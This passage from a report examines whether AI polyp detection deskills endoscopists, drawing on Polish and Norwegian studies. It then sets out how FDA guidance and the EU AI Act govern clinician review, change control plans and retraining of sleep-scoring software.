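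In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and removes adenomas, which are polyps (growths on the bowel wall) that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points.

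The study covered four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021 for a trial in which it was on some days and off on others. It compared procedures from about three months before the centres introduced the software with those from three months afterwards. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Procedures | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
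| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI may make clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

The bottom row complicates this explanation. In an earlier trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. If the endoscopists had kept their original ability, they should have reached about 34% with AI on. They reached only 25.3%, close to the 27% expected from a starting rate of 22.4%, so whatever lowered detection seems to have affected procedures with AI as well. The endoscopists may have become less attentive in general, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

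There is good reason to suspect that the mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients examined without AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned, and that the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long the endoscopist spent inspecting the bowel.

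The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so the women account for about two thirds of the overall fall. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average even when nothing has changed. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure stayed the same, so any adenomas the endoscopists missed were probably less dangerous kinds.

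Comparing two short periods reduces the influence of slow trends in skill, but not of sudden events such as the suspension of screening. Data from similar centres that had not introduced AI would have shown how much detection fell for other reasons.

### Lost skill or lower attention

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

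| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI significantly helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they were using it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside this range, though the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps. The results for the inexperienced endoscopists are harder to interpret because the three phases took them many months, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

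This was not an exact replication, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may therefore be temporary. If so, "lower attention" might describe it better than "lost skill". Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this idea. People's eyes moved less when they used polyp detection software, and mammogram readers detected less when they expected computer support.

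Two other studies also show little sign of lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better on their own than those who trained conventionally. That study included only six people, so differences in talent could have had a large effect.

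### Why a loss of skill is hard to see

A clinician acting as the safeguard needs to catch what the software misses, so a loss of skill matters most in those cases. Suppose the software marks 90% of polyps, the endoscopist would notice 80% unaided, and the two miss polyps independently. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the endoscopist's unaided rate falls to 60%, the combined miss rate doubles to 4%. A clinic that tracks only AI-assisted procedures would see detection fall from 98% to 96%, even though the endoscopist's unaided rate fell by 20 percentage points.

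The software can mark only what the camera shows, so a good result still depends on an endoscopist who inspects every fold of the bowel.

Loss of skill becomes more visible when software fails. In MASAI, technical failures prevented the program from analysing 342 examinations, and radiologists double-read them as usual. This backup works only while enough radiologists can read well without AI. Software can also get worse without failing outright. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues may overlook a change in performance after an update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its software on a separate set of cases representing its own patients.

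### Choices for a clinic

Clinics that use AI must decide who reads the cases it rates low-risk. Dratsch and colleagues' results support giving single readings to experienced radiologists. Junior radiologists would then read the high-risk cases, where a second reader can correct them, but would see fewer ordinary mammograms during training.

A clinic also has to decide how many people read each case. A Spanish study kept two radiologists on every examination and gave both of them AI support. According to Hernström and colleagues, detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, but the clinic saved no readings, and the study compared these women with earlier patients instead of a randomised group. A clinic that uses single reading could check a random sample of low-risk cases, as a sleep laboratory can with epochs scored at high confidence, but this works less well in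 screening because cancer is so rare. On the earlier estimate, 1,000 extra readings would include about one detectable cancer. A set of past mammograms with known outcomes would give much more information for the same effort.

The best time to show the AI's result is still uncertain. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading first, and trials of chatbot advice and arousal scoring have tested similar arrangements. In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's marks only after their own reading, but they saw its risk scores beforehand. Researchers are now comparing AI support that appears immediately with support that appears only on request, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Endoscopists have less choice because they move the camera as they search. To see the software's marks only after forming an opinion, they would have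 to inspect the same stretch of bowel twice.

The Polish endoscopists did almost half of their later procedures without AI. If AI caused their detection to fall, alternating days with and without it was not enough to maintain their skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which endoscopists would work with and without AI in a random order.

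Unaided practice may also harm patients. In the Norwegian study, AI made no significant difference to experienced endoscopists' detection, so working without it sometimes would probably do their patients little harm. Inexperienced endoscopists have the most to learn from unaided practice, but the risk to their patients would also be greatest, because AI helped these endoscopists find more polyps.

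## Rules for human oversight and for models that change

Clinics decide much of their own review process, but medical device law governs which software they can buy and how it may change afterwards. For example, a sleep laboratory might buy approved scoring software and have technologists correct its output every morning. After a few months, the manager might want the model retrained monthly on those corrections. The rules for each step depend on whether the laboratory is in the United States or the European Union.

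### Buying the software

US law exempts some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment, from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the conditions. The software must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must support a clinician's judgement without replacing it. The clinician must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

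Sleep scoring software analyses signals from sensors on the patient, so it is a device even if it explains its labels well. A clinician's ability to review the reasoning matters more for programs that might qualify for the exemption, such as a chatbot that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. A program that reads a finished sleep report and lists treatment options might also qualify, since the FDA gives a similar example involving a heart-monitor report.

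To make review possible, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and tested the software, and a warning when a patient's data are missing or corrupted. The agency excludes software for time-critical decisions, because clinicians would have too little time to check the advice and automation bias increases under pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not defined "time critical".

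This condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do and does not require evidence that they catch more errors. In Hwang and colleagues' study, technicians could see the basis for each sleep stage but noticed wrong labels no more often than they did without explanations.

For software that does count as a device, the FDA can make clinician review part of the approved use. When FDA (2024) cleared SleepStageML, a sleep-staging program from Beacon Biosignals, the approved use stated that "All outputs are subject to review by a qualified clinician." In the main clinical study, three technologists independently scored recordings from 100 patients, and Beacon compared the software's labels with the stage that at least two of them chose. The study tested the labels before anyone corrected them, so it did not measure how well a reviewer would find the software's mistakes.

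The laboratory could also look for AASM certification. The academy's pilot programme, which began in 2023, covered only sleep stages. Software had to be at least as accurate as manual scoring, and the academy compared the software's answers with an expert panel's after a video call. Certification lasted two years. Versions of EnsoSleep, Somnolyzer and DOMINO passed.

The full programme has since replaced the pilot, and its certificates last three years, according to AASM. Each certificate names a particular version, such as EnsoSleep 8.3, but monthly retraining would produce 36 new versions in three years. AASM does not specify in its public description whether a retrained version would remain certified. Like the SleepStageML study, the certification test measures the software's own scoring, without a technologist's corrections.

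### Reviewing its output

The EU's AI Act deals with the reviewer more directly. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that makes the software, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build in oversight measures where feasible, or identify measures for the hospital to put in place. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

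A provider of sleep software might show the model's probabilities, warn that the model often confuses N1 with Wake, and make a suggested arousal as easy to reject as to accept. The Esslingen interface, by contrast, prompted scorers only to add marks.

Hospitals are "deployers" under the Act, so Article 26 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A hospital could meet the training requirement with a course on automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, because flawed advice still misled the trained physicians in the first Lahore trial.

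These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The new date for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, is 2 December 2027.

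The rules for medical devices could change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal that would make device law the main framework for medical AI. For now, the laboratory's software falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Retraining could therefore affect whether Article 14 applies to the laboratory's software.

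Laboratory managers share the lawmakers' concern about over-reliance. In a survey of sleep laboratory supervisors for the trade magazine *Sleep Review*, Roy asked how worried they were about various problems, on a five-point scale:

| Concern | Average score |
|---|---|
| Staff relying too heavily on automatic results | 3.83 |
| Less review of the raw data | 3.71 |
| Technologists losing their jobs | 3.58 |
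| Software performing worse than a human scorer | 3.52 |
| Technical problems | 3.46 |

The order of the concerns deserves little weight. Roy does not state the number of respondents, but percentages elsewhere in the survey, such as 41.7% and 29.2%, would fit 24 people. If there were 24, the top two concerns would differ by three points when all the answers are added up.

A third of the supervisors named AASM certification as the most important factor in a purchase. One wrote that if the academy approved an accurate program and the laboratory no longer needed someone to correct its scoring, "this all becomes beneficial". Certification could encourage laboratories to review less of the scoring, although certified software still needs checking.

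### Retraining under a change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new FDA authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission if it follows the plan. SleepStageML was the first sleep device cleared with such a plan, according to AASM's *Beacon Biosignals receives FDA clearance for sleep staging software*. Its plan covers updates to the model, to signal processing before and after scoring, and to the signal quality check.

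The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Like the December 2024 version, which supplies the details below, it asks for a description of the changes, a method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. For monthly retraining, the manufacturer would have to specify:

- which parts of the model may change, how often, and whether software or a person makes each update;
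- whether every customer receives the same update or each site gets its own, and which local conditions justify a difference;
- how the manufacturer will collect and label data, retrain the model and keep the test recordings separate;
- the tests and pass marks, and how it will release the update, inform users and monitor the results.

The FDA expects manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up. If each monthly update were allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, a model could lose 12 points in a year and still pass every test against its predecessor. If an update misses its pass mark because of the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the update.

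A manufacturer that updates its model monthly could also end up testing it on the same recordings 12 times a year, which risks fitting the model to them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this but doesn't prescribe a method.

#### Can the laboratory's corrections serve as labels?

The FDA's questions about the reference standard expose the main weakness of the manager's idea. The FDA asks how many clinicians supplied the labels, what information they saw and whether any part of the process was automated. It also asks whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the model's errors or tend to occur on the same cases.

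Technologists' corrections do badly on the last question, because every wrong label they leave unchanged is the model's own error. The laboratory could still offer its corrections for training, but the manufacturer should test the retrained model on nights that several people scored without seeing the software's labels.

The plan also has to allow the kind of labels the manufacturer uses. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan. The manufacturer needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the retraining. A sleep software company would probably need one too if its plan specified the majority vote of three technologists but the company used one technologist's corrections instead.

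#### Can the plan cover one site?

A plan can cover adaptation to one site. In another version of the ventilator example, the manufacturer needs no new submission because it retrains the model to improve performance at particular sites, follows the plan and releases the update only where it applies. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar about the 2024 version, officials urged manufacturers planning local or automatic updates to consult the agency early.

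The choice of test recordings could decide whether a local update passes. The FDA says test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. The version of U-Sleep fine-tuned at Bern would have passed a test at Bern alone, but would probably have failed one on the public datasets. For a version that only Bern will use, the Bern result matters more.

The laboratory's supplier may have no plan. Plans are optional, and only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Without a plan, monthly retraining could require 12 submissions a year. The supplier might more realistically collect corrections from many customers and use them in an occasional major release.

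### Changes in Europe, and who counts as the manufacturer

The AI Act similarly treats a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in that assessment do not count as substantial modifications. It is less clear whether this provision covers a model that engineers retrain in monthly batches, whereas the FDA's guidance explicitly covers both manual and automatic updates.

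The Medical Device Regulation, which applies now, has no equally explicit system of advance plans. A manufacturer may need approval from its notified body, the independent organisation that certifies the device, before making a significant change. International regulators are trying to align their approaches, and Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports new shared guidance for software.

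The laboratory's duties depend largely on who retrains the model. If the laboratory sends its corrections to the company, and the company trains, tests and releases the new version, the company remains the manufacturer. Correcting a label or changing a setting as the instructions allow also does not make the laboratory a manufacturer.

A hospital whose own engineers fine-tune the model, by contrast, may take on a manufacturer's legal duties. Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation applies the manufacturer's obligations to anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 25 will similarly make a hospital the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. US rules treat an organisation that significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications as a remanufacturer,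 with a manufacturer's duties. Given how much fine-tuning changed performance in Bern, a hospital would find it hard to argue that its changes were too minor for these rules to apply.

European hospitals can make devices for their own use under lighter rules, but one condition is that no equivalent product on the market adequately meets their patients' needs. A laboratory that has just bought such a product would struggle to show this. It might have a case if, for example, the software worked badly on its patients with Parkinson's disease, but a preference for its own scoring style would probably not be enough.

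### What an inspector can check

Regulators can check a model more easily than they can check the technologist who reviews its scoring. A fixed version of the model normally gives the same labels every time it scores the same recording, so an inspector can repeat the manufacturer's test. A technologist's performance varies with fatigue, workload and trust in the software.

The laboratory can easily document that review took place. A training certificate shows that the technologist was qualified, a signature shows who accepted the scoring, and a log shows when they opened the recording and what they changed. None of these records shows whether the technologist would have noticed a wrong label. Few corrections may mean that the technologist was careless or that the software was accurate. Review time is also unreliable. The Esslingen scorer who accepted nearly every suggestion finished unusually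 fast, but someone could accept the same suggestions slowly, and the log would suggest a more careful review.

Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance sets a maximum share of errors that reviewers may miss. Such a limit would be hard to enforce for N1, where good scorers often disagree. It would be more practical for plain errors, such as an N3 label on an epoch with no slow waves. A laboratory could plant such errors in old recordings and mix those recordings with the day's work, so that a missed error would not affect a current patient's report. The share found would give an inspector direct evidence about the quality of review.
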